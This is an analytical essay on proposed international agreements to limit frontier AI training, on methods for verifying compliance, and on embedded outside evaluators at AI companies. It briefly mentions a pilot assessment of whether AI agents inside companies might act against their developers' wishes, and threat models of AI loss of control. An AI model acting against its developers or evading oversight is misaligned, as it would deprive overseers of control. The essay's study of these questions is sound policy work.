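*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that four MIRI researchers published in November 2025. It would restrict AI research as well as large training runs, whereas the nuclear test bans left weapons laboratories free to continue their research. A coalition led by the United States and China would try to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which might take decades. The paper defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A state that refused to join would lose its supply of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it could face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack.

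### Limits on runs, chips and research

Members could carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP without permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to disclose the training code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members could not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a run, or add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the agreement. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

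Many developers had already passed that ceiling. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, and because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a run at the ceiling in November 2026 would produce a model about as capable as a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would have produced in August 2025.

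This is a level cap for new runs, but it would work much like a freeze in place because members could keep using the models they already had. A company that had only reached 10²³ FLOP could never train a model to match one that a competitor had already trained on 10²⁷. It could use downloadable models released by others, but could not retrain them much. To bring in states whose developers are behind, the leading members would probably have to share access to their best models. The draft doesn't require this, although its plan for a gradual start mentions pooling resources so that countries can benefit from AI without separate programmes.

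The chip rules apply to any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to register every such group and place it in a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. A developer with 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so it could not easily break the main limit with a small, unmonitored group of chips.

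The research restrictions are meant to keep inspectors from having to look for individual chips. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, after three years a single H100 could do more than 16 could at the start. Members would therefore restrict research on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. A state with a large chip industry would have to limit its chip research as well as its AI training if it joined.

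The draft assumes that members can safely keep running existing models, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models could not do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true, so members would now also have to stop their existing models from doing restricted research. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive controls. It would also make membership less attractive to states that want to use AI freely.

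### What a state gains by joining and loses by refusing

The draft reserves large groups of AI chips for members and denies non-members access "for the safety of the Parties". The table shows what joining or refusing would mean in practice.

| | A member | A state that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Can buy them, with tracking | Sellers may not supply them without special approval |
| Machines for making AI chips | Can buy them if the United States and China both agree | Sellers may not supply them without special approval |
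| Other advanced chips | Can buy them from members freely | Sellers need authorisation and must track them |
| AI services | Can run existing models on its own monitored chips | Can rent monitored chips in member states, unless members forbid it |
| Its own training | Up to 10²⁴ FLOP, with permission above 10²² | Has accepted no limit, but others may act to stop it |
| Pressure if others suspect it | Clarification, inspection, then the same penalties | Sanctions, visa bans and frozen assets, then sabotage or force |

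The restriction on other advanced chips could hurt a holdout as much as the AI chip restriction. These other chips would include any made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, such as those in smartphones. Members could still authorise sales, but the holdout's electronics industry would depend on their approval.

A state that only wanted AI services would lose little by refusing to join under the draft as written, because it could rent computing power from members. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also cut off remote access to chips and models. That would give states a stronger reason to join, but much of the harm would fall on people who had nothing to do with training.

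### How far chip denial would slow a holdout

A holdout would still have its existing chips after a ban on new ones. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to complete a training run at the treaty's ceiling and a run a thousand times larger, the size of the leader's run in the earlier example. It uses the draft's assumptions about the speed of an H100.

| H100s available | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
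|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 4 months |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 12 days |

Chip denial could therefore keep a state with 10,000 chips from matching the largest runs for some time, but it couldn't stop that state from breaking the treaty's limit. It would be least effective against a state that already had 100,000 chips. Some chips would also get through, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

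Better training methods would weaken the ban further. If a holdout with 10,000 chips made its methods three times as efficient each year, after two years it could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run in about four months instead of 3.2 years. It would probably improve more slowly, because most of the world's AI researchers would have stopped this kind of work. Still, the ban would only delay holdouts, and it would delay them longer if members imposed it before holdouts could stockpile chips.

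The ban also needs the cooperation of Taiwan, where TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. China would object to Taiwan joining as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but considers itself bound by its principles and accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

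### Companies with a reason to keep their country out

An AI company in a state outside the treaty would have good reason to lobby its government not to join. Membership would end the company's largest training runs and put its chips under foreign monitoring. If the state stayed out, the company could hire researchers whose work member states had restricted, and it might not need many. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, whom Scher and colleagues cite, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with enough computing power to develop a frontier model.

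Reluctance could spread from one such state to others. If one country became a refuge for AI developers, companies in neighboring countries could argue that joining the treaty would only lead their researchers to move there. Companies in member states could threaten to move, and their governments might then ask for looser limits, as Canada and Japan did after the United States refused to ratify Kyoto.

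The draft guards against this in two ways. It would bar members from funding, teaching or collaborating on prohibited research abroad, and its chip ban would make it hard for a company that moved to a holdout state to get chips. The ban would also lead cloud providers and companies that run AI models to lobby for joining, since they would want new chips. In most countries, far more companies use models than train them. The governments hardest to persuade would be those with a strong developer and a large stock of chips, and their refusal would also be the most dangerous.

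### Persuading the United States and China

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition that includes the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. That is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips. But the coalition's rewards and penalties would exist only after it formed, so they can't explain why the United States and China would form it.

The draft offers those two control. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. They would receive all the information the treaty produced and run their own checks. Inspectors would also have less access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, which would make it easier for both to join but harder for either to trust the other.

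But the United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. They estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years. A joint pause would therefore provide more time than an American one, but not the decades they think might be necessary.

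The authors also concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree. For these two states, which matter most, the draft depends largely on persuading leaders of the danger. The authors argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough reason to agree. A leader who doubts that figure might still want a halt to prevent mass unemployment or a destabilising arms race.

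The control that attracts the first two members could put off the others. The Executive Council could amend the treaty without the consent of other members, which could only make recommendations. A French or Indian company would need American and Chinese approval for a training run of 10²³ FLOP. India could complain, as it did about the 1996 test ban, that the rules favoured the established powers. The council could offer a seat to an important holdout, but every new member would gain a veto, and the council is meant to stay small so that it can respond quickly.

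The consensus rule also makes it almost impossible to discipline the two leaders, the United States and China. The Executive Council decides whether a member has violated the treaty, so it could not find either country in breach unless that country agreed. Each would have to rely on its own ability to respond to the other.

### Threatening a nuclear-armed holdout

If trade restrictions and sanctions failed, any member could take what the draft calls a Protective Action, such as a cyberattack on a holdout's data centre, the seizure of its chips or an air strike. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The member would have to explain it publicly, state the conditions for ending it and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action beforehand, or afterwards in an emergency.

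The draft's historical examples suggest that this threat would work best against weaker states. Its examples of sabotage and air strikes are Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2010 and 2025, and neither country had nuclear weapons. After North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge did not stop its weapons programme. A holdout with nuclear weapons, such as Russia or India, could reasonably expect a similarly cautious response.

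If it were wrong, the result could be a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass nuclear exchange. By that comparison, a strike would reduce the danger only if it were less likely to start a nuclear exchange than the holdout's project was to produce superintelligence. Members might accept that risk to stop a project close to success, but they should not accept it to stop a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a size many companies had exceeded by 2025. Yet the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so even a run of that size could give a member legal grounds to act.

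The authors defend the explicit threat as a way to avoid carrying it out, since a holdout that knows exactly what would provoke an attack is less likely to provoke one by mistake. They argue that the threat has to deter even a government that expects superintelligence to be beneficial. But it will deter such a government only if that government believes treaty members are frightened enough to risk war. A government that thinks the danger from superintelligence is imaginary may take the threat for a bluff or a pretext to hold back a competitor.

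Members could make the threat more believable by limiting it. They might reserve force for runs far above the ceiling, and answer smaller breaches by a nuclear-armed state with sanctions and an escalator clause like those in the 1936 naval treaty. The holdout could then do some dangerous work, which the draft's authors think is too great a risk for the world.

### A start in stages

Because neither leading government is ready for the full treaty, the appendix describes one way to build up to it. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It has six stages:

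1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential information on their most important AI systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance. Other countries begin to disclose their data centres and large models.
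3. They negotiate the training, chip and research limits, and test ways to check compliance.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Members use the time to work on making superintelligence safe, and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They put the solutions into practice and build superintelligence safely.

The first two stages would suit a state that distrusts its rivals, since it could see how they behaved before accepting any limit. A state that rejects the danger would also give up very little in these stages. But large training runs could continue until stage four. A government could stop at stage two and claim to be cooperating, much as Meta can now point to the White House accord.

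Delay would also make the later stages harder. The authors themselves argue against waiting because chips spread, governments may build secret data centres, and models may become dangerous to run as well as to train. If the early stages took three years, the threefold yearly improvement in methods would make a run at the ceiling 27 times as effective. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling, asking states to give up more each time.

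### Two designs that would allow larger runs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a developer could exceed a FLOP threshold if it submitted its model to testing. Government AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during development. If they judged the risk of misuse, malfunction or loss of control unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure that the model's development stopped. The treaty's condition therefore concerns the danger of a particular model, whereas a conditional commitment depends on whether rivals hold back.

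Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can accept this proposal more easily than the MIRI draft, because they expect their models to pass. A developer that distrusts its rivals gets less reassurance than it would from Alaga and Schuett's joint pause, because only the model that failed has to stop. If a leading developer's model failed, a competitor with a similar model could overtake it until the institutes failed that model too.

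Each country might also end up judging its own developers. Scholefield and colleagues want the United States and China to be members, and note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations shared similar functions. American companies would be unlikely to pause if Chinese companies could pass tests that nobody else could repeat.

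The tests can be inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can answer difficult biology questions isn't necessarily dangerous, although one that can't answer them probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer could use that uncertainty to contest an order to pause. The treaty would let the institutes put the burden on the developer to show that its model was safe enough.

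Scholefield and colleagues consider sharing the benefits of AI and restricting trade the most promising inducements. They describe a plan by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation certifies states that meet its standards, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Some other proposals would offer a share in a joint international laboratory and allow only that laboratory to exceed the limit, an exemption that Scholefield and colleagues reject.

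Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let states import advanced chips only if their regulation of frontier AI was certified. A holdout would give up much less than under the MIRI draft, since a certified state could keep its AI industry and continue to train large models within its rules. The agreement would appeal most to countries that want to build data centres but can't make their own chips.

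Like any ban on chip sales, Belfield's plan would do little to constrain a state that makes its own chips. Strict certification rules would give strong developers a reason to stay out, while lenient ones might let certified states race one another using chips the agreement guarantees them. A state might also pass good laws and fail to enforce them, so certification would have to cover what its companies actually do.

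### When the limits should end

A holdout may accept a limit for five years but refuse the same limit without an end date. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that the limit is worth 2 a year to it if the danger is real and −1 a year if not. On average, the limit is worth −0.1 a year, or −2 over 20 years, so the government refuses.

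Now suppose the limit ends after five years, everyone will know by then whether the danger is real, and members will renew the limit for 15 more years if it is. The first five years are worth −0.5, and the possible renewal is worth 0.3 × 15 × 2, or 9, so the government now expects to gain 8.5 by joining. The argument depends on the evidence becoming clearer in the first five years. If it doesn't, the government loses a little and leaves.

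The MIRI draft has no end date. The restrictions are meant to end after years of proven success in making AI systems reliable, broad agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to surrender or disable its registered chips and its equipment for making more. Members could still act against it after it left. In practice, a state that joined would give up the ability to withdraw and race to develop AI.

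In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends easier terms for a similar limit on computation. During a first phase of five years, a new organisation would propose the conditions for loosening the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on those conditions by the end of that phase, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. Finke expects states to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, particularly because their views of AI may change quickly.

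The two designs give bargaining power to different members. Under the MIRI draft, the limit continues until the United States and China both agree to loosen it, so the more cautious of the two can keep it in place. Under Finke's terms, a member that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. That option makes reluctant states easier to recruit, but it could mean that the agreement only postpones the race. Finke suggests that moving to the next phase might require only the consent of a chosen group of members, so that one reluctant state could not block it.

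Finke warns that a known end date could also lead developers to spend the five years preparing for a burst of work and lobbying against renewal. A condition based on progress in safety would avoid this, but it is harder to check. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If members had loosened the limit after the first result, they would have acted too early.

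Finke would also let a member leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke is thinking of a state outside the agreement that gets enough chips for a run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so four months' notice should let members respond in time. If every state capable of frontier development had joined, Finke would remove the right to leave. A reluctant state might therefore get easier exit terms if others stayed out, which gives it another reason not to join last.

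Members could combine the two approaches by setting a five-year term for everyone and requiring any member that left early to give up some of its chips. The term would reassure a state that doubts the danger, and the requirement would reassure its rivals that it couldn't leave with everything it needed for a large run.

The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Inducements to join | Penalties for refusing | Main condition | Exit |
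|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | New chips and continued use of existing models; council seats for the leading states | No AI chips, sanctions, possible sabotage or attack | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP, registered chips, restricted research | No end date; 12 months' notice and loss of large chip groups |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Large runs may continue if models pass; possible shared benefits | Possible trade restrictions | Work on a model stops if safety institutes find its risk unacceptable | Not specified |
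| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Imports of advanced chips | No imports of advanced chips | Certified regulation of frontier AI | Chip imports stop if certification ends |
| Fixed-term limit (Finke) | A set end date and a right to leave | Pressure from members to sign | A limit on training computation until members agree how to loosen it | Five years, with a possible two-year extension; four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances |

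## Inspecting a rival's data centres and laboratories

Members of any treaty on training runs would need to know whether the others were complying. But no developer wants to admit inspectors who might leave with its model weights, its training methods or knowledge of how its country's armed forces use AI. Verification therefore has to use methods that the inspected developer can tolerate and still produce results that rivals trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues call the conflict between these needs the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

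*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) address the same problem. Scher and Thiergart plan for a state that would spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train one model across many small data centres, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.

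### What inspectors have to account for

Suppose a state that has so far refused a limit declares a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and promises that no training run there exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft treaty, the chips would need about 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach that total. That is 28 million of the 88 million chip-hours available there in a year. To check the promise, inspectors only have to account for enough of the year's chip-hours that fewer than 28 million, or 32 per cent, remain unexplained. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

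Under a lower limit, much smaller gaps could hide a forbidden run. With MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, 0.3 per cent of the year would be enough. Gaps also add up across a country. Ten such data centres with 10 per cent of their time unexplained would have a total of 88 million spare chip-hours, enough for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP if developers can spread a run over several sites.

### Counting the chips

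Inspectors would begin by checking that the declared chips exist and stay where they are. The owner would register every chip, and inspectors would visit to look for a random sample. If 500 of 10,000 chips were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would have to look for about 300 chips for the same chance of detection. Between visits, they would rely on cameras and controls at the perimeter.

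None of this requires access to what the chips compute, so the developer's weights and methods stay private. But inspectors learn where a country keeps its computing power and how much it has. The MIRI draft treaty would permit an air strike on a holdout's data centre as a last resort, so a government considering it might regard the register as a list of targets.

Counting chips can't reveal those that nobody declared. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in use when they wrote. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart trust tracking new chips more than searching for secret data centres, though they think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

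### Measuring the traffic between chips

Next, the inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly send each other large amounts of data about how its parameters should change. Chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups and send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Connections within a group would be fast, but those between groups would be too slow for ordinary training.

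A group of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so this cap on traffic would make a forbidden run impractical in the example. The same group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only 90 days, so the cap would not be enough under the MIRI draft. The cap would also become less reliable if developers found ways to train with less communication. The owner could easily tolerate it, since inspectors would look at cables and switches without seeing any code. However, the cap would prevent large training runs that the treaty allowed, so it suits data centres that only run finished models.

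For other data centres, Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the work the owner has declared. Both sides would have to examine the devices beforehand, because a tap that leaked the data could be used for spying.

### Running some of the work again

The owner could also keep a log of everything the chips did, along with the code, the data and copies of each model saved at intervals. Inspectors would choose stretches of the log at random and redo the computation they record, starting from one saved copy. If the result didn't match the next saved copy, the log would be wrong.

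Suppose the log divides the year into 10,000 equal stretches, each covering as much work as one chip does in a year, and that a false entry always fails the check. The table shows how much work inspectors would have to repeat to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false entry if the data centre had secretly carried out one training run at the limit.

| Limit | Share of the log that would be false | Stretches to repeat | H100s needed to repeat them within a year |
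|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% | 8 | 8 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2% | about 90 | about 90 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.3% | about 900 | about 900 |

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, the inspectors' chips would cost about $250,000 for the highest limit and $28 million for the lowest. Even $28 million is small compared with the cost of the data centre. But whoever repeats the work has to handle the code, data and weights that the developer wants to protect.

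All three reports therefore call for a computing site that both sides have checked and trust. The work would be repeated there in private, and the inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve. The two sides would have to agree on the building, the chips and every program that ran there. They would also need a rule for small mismatches, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

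The log also has to cover the whole year. Baker and colleagues would use sensors such as power meters to estimate the total work the chips did, and compare this with the log. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could show what kind of work a determined state was doing. Both positions can be right, because a meter can show that the chips were busy without identifying the work.

### Devices in or beside the chips

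A chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. If a server gets an answer within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres from it, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs its answer with a secret digital key, so the method fails if anyone extracts the key. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable states. They expect more secure chips to take at least two years to develop, and more than a year after that to replace most of those in use.

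They think states could add a separate security processor to existing chips sooner, after one or two years of development and about a year of manufacturing and fitting. A sealed case would enclose the processor and the AI chip, and might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor could also compare the chip's memory with the declared work, without revealing the contents to anyone.

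Inspectors would then need fewer visits, but the inspected state would have to trust the hardware. It would worry about a backdoor in a device that its rival had helped to design. It would worry more if the device could also disable the chip, as it could if chips needed an operating licence from an international regulator. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such use, and a holdout could reasonably ask to be one of them.

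### What the staff know

A large training run needs engineers, and some of them may report a breach. If 200 people knew of a forbidden run and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent. If only 20 people knew, it would be 18 per cent. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. Whistleblowing and interviews could both begin almost immediately and could expose any kind of breach, including one at an undeclared site.

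The numbers in that example are invented, and the real ones depend on how loyal staff are and what happens to people who speak up. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowing and interviews are likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. They also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own government, which would matter most in the states that are hardest to inspect by other means.

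National intelligence agencies can look for large purchases of chips or new power supplies without the holdout's permission. But Harack and colleagues doubt that agencies can reliably find out what another state's computers are calculating, so intelligence is better suited to finding an undeclared data centre than to checking a declared one.

### How soon states could rely on these methods

The table brings together what each method needs, using the assessments by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues.

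| Method | What it can establish | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and visits | The declared chips are in place | The building | Possible now; a register would take under a year |
| Cap on traffic | Groups of chips are not training one model together | Cables and switches | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Network taps | Traffic matches the declared work | Data passing between chips, read by a vetted device | Needs devices and methods of analysis |
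| Repeated work and power meters | The log is accurate and complete | Code, data and saved models, at a trusted site | Has unsolved technical problems |
| Added processors | Location and type of work | Each chip, temporarily | One to two years, then about a year to fit |
| Features built into chips | Location and a record of activity | New chips, unless existing ones prove secure | At least two years, then over a year to replace old chips |
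| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know and will tell | Staff | Possible now |
| Intelligence | Undeclared sites and purchases | No permission | Possible now |

The three reports disagree about how soon states could verify compliance with rules on data centres. Scher and Thiergart think states probably could even if the need came very soon, provided that governments were determined and opened their sites. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think staff-based methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress.

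Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from how much access they expect a state to allow. Scher and Thiergart would use on-site inspectors to make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues want methods that would work even where a data centre handled military secrets, which rules out most of what an inspector could do today. They also differ over small sites. Baker and colleagues cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues would cover small data centres as well, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run.

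Inspectors could use chip counts, traffic caps and interviews to check a high limit on a few large, declared data centres soon after governments agreed to it. Checking a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require equipment that was still being researched in 2025. A holdout that cares about secrecy also has a reason to prefer the high limit, since inspectors would need to see less.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

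Inspection of AI companies is further along and relies mainly on people. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in September, and that Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station permanently inside the largest banks.

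OpenAI had already tried a smaller version in the summer, which The Straits Times described in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic's arrangement began in October, and CNA reported its terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. At Anthropic's invitation, METR had also begun a separate review in August, before the September commitments. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

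| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, escorted, using OpenAI's devices; internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary only; OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had |
| METR's review of Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | Data on computation, staffing and unreleased models; about 15 interviews | Anthropic could remove non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
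| METR inside Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six people with company laptops, offices and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can remove narrowly defined information; METR can object publicly |

The evaluators' terms improved over these months, though Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish. Anthropic gives most evaluators less favourable terms than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biological risk nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess.

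Even METR's six people have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture could matter for a training limit, because an evaluator who was not told the number of parameters could not use the usual estimate of a run's size and would have to work from chip-hours instead.

There are also very few of them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His objection is fair for a general safety audit, but six people might be enough to check one number, such as the size of the largest training run since a given date.

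### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's review shows what insiders can establish and how much of it a rival can see. METR compared the recent progress of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, with their progress between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

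METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-defined tasks. It cautioned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

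METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. In informal polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest model, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence, because they had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

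METR was surest about computation, which is the most encouraging part of its review for a training limit. A company's records of its training runs show fairly definitely how much computation it used. The limit Amodei wants, on the speed of progress, would be much harder to check, because the measured speed depends on the tests and the starting date. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on speed, which the company meets when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the review, and based this view on the published version.

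Most readers have to take METR's word for its findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He has a point, because the evidence would help the rivals whom the inspection was meant to reassure. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and METR would be the only outsider who knew.

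The review found a difference between what Anthropic believed and what it told the public. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion. These criticisms are signs of independence, because METR depends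 on Anthropic for access.

Rivals may still want to know who pays the inspector. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees for this work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators.

The company under inspection, for its part, worries about whether the inspector can keep its secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. An organisation that held the secrets of several leading developers would be a more attractive target than any one of them, so it is safer for evaluators to work on the company's own devices and leave the evidence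 there.

### Which comes first, the deal or the inspection?

A holdout may refuse inspection until it has a deal, because otherwise it would give up secrets for nothing, while the other parties may refuse a deal until they have inspected, because they don't know what the holdout has. Each position is reasonable, but together they can prevent both the inspection and the deal.

The two sides could open their sites to each other at the same time. This works best if their secrets are similarly valuable. A side that is ahead reveals more valuable methods than it learns, and a side with many more data centres has more to open. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are close competitors, never completed their deal to test each other's models.

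Inspection in stages lets a holdout find out whether the others are serious before it has given up all its secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full inspection does a holdout 3 units of harm through lost secrecy, that a working deal is worth 8 units to it, and that it sees a 30 per cent chance that the others will go through with one. If it has to accept full inspection at the start, its expected gain is 0.3 × 8 − 3, or −0.6, so it refuses. If the first stage does only 1 unit of harm and shows whether the others are serious, the holdout can stop there when they aren't. It suffers the other 2 units only if they are, so its expected gain is −1 + 0.3 × (8 − 2), or 0.8, and it agrees to begin.

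The state could first register the chips in the example data centre, then admit visitors, and let inspectors repeat the centre's work only after the others had done the same. The early stages have to require something of the others that an insincere government would not do. If they give up nothing by registering chips, registration won't show whether they mean to accept a limit.

The parties could also sign the deal first and make the limit binding later. Inspections would start on signature, and the limit would take effect once inspectors had confirmed each named state's declarations. If they hadn't done so within a year, the deal would lapse. The holdout would have a signed agreement before it admitted inspectors, and nobody would have to stop training before seeing the results. In the meantime, each side could hand over an encrypted list of its data centres and release the key when the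 limit took effect. The others could then check that the list hadn't changed since signing.

If neither side will let the other inspect its sites, a third party that both accept could do so and report that no run had exceeded the limit, without sharing the evidence. Harack and colleagues consider putting the shared computing site on neutral ground for a similar reason. States would probably each want to approve the inspectors and have some of their own experts examine the equipment. Starting would be easier for companies, because METR has already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

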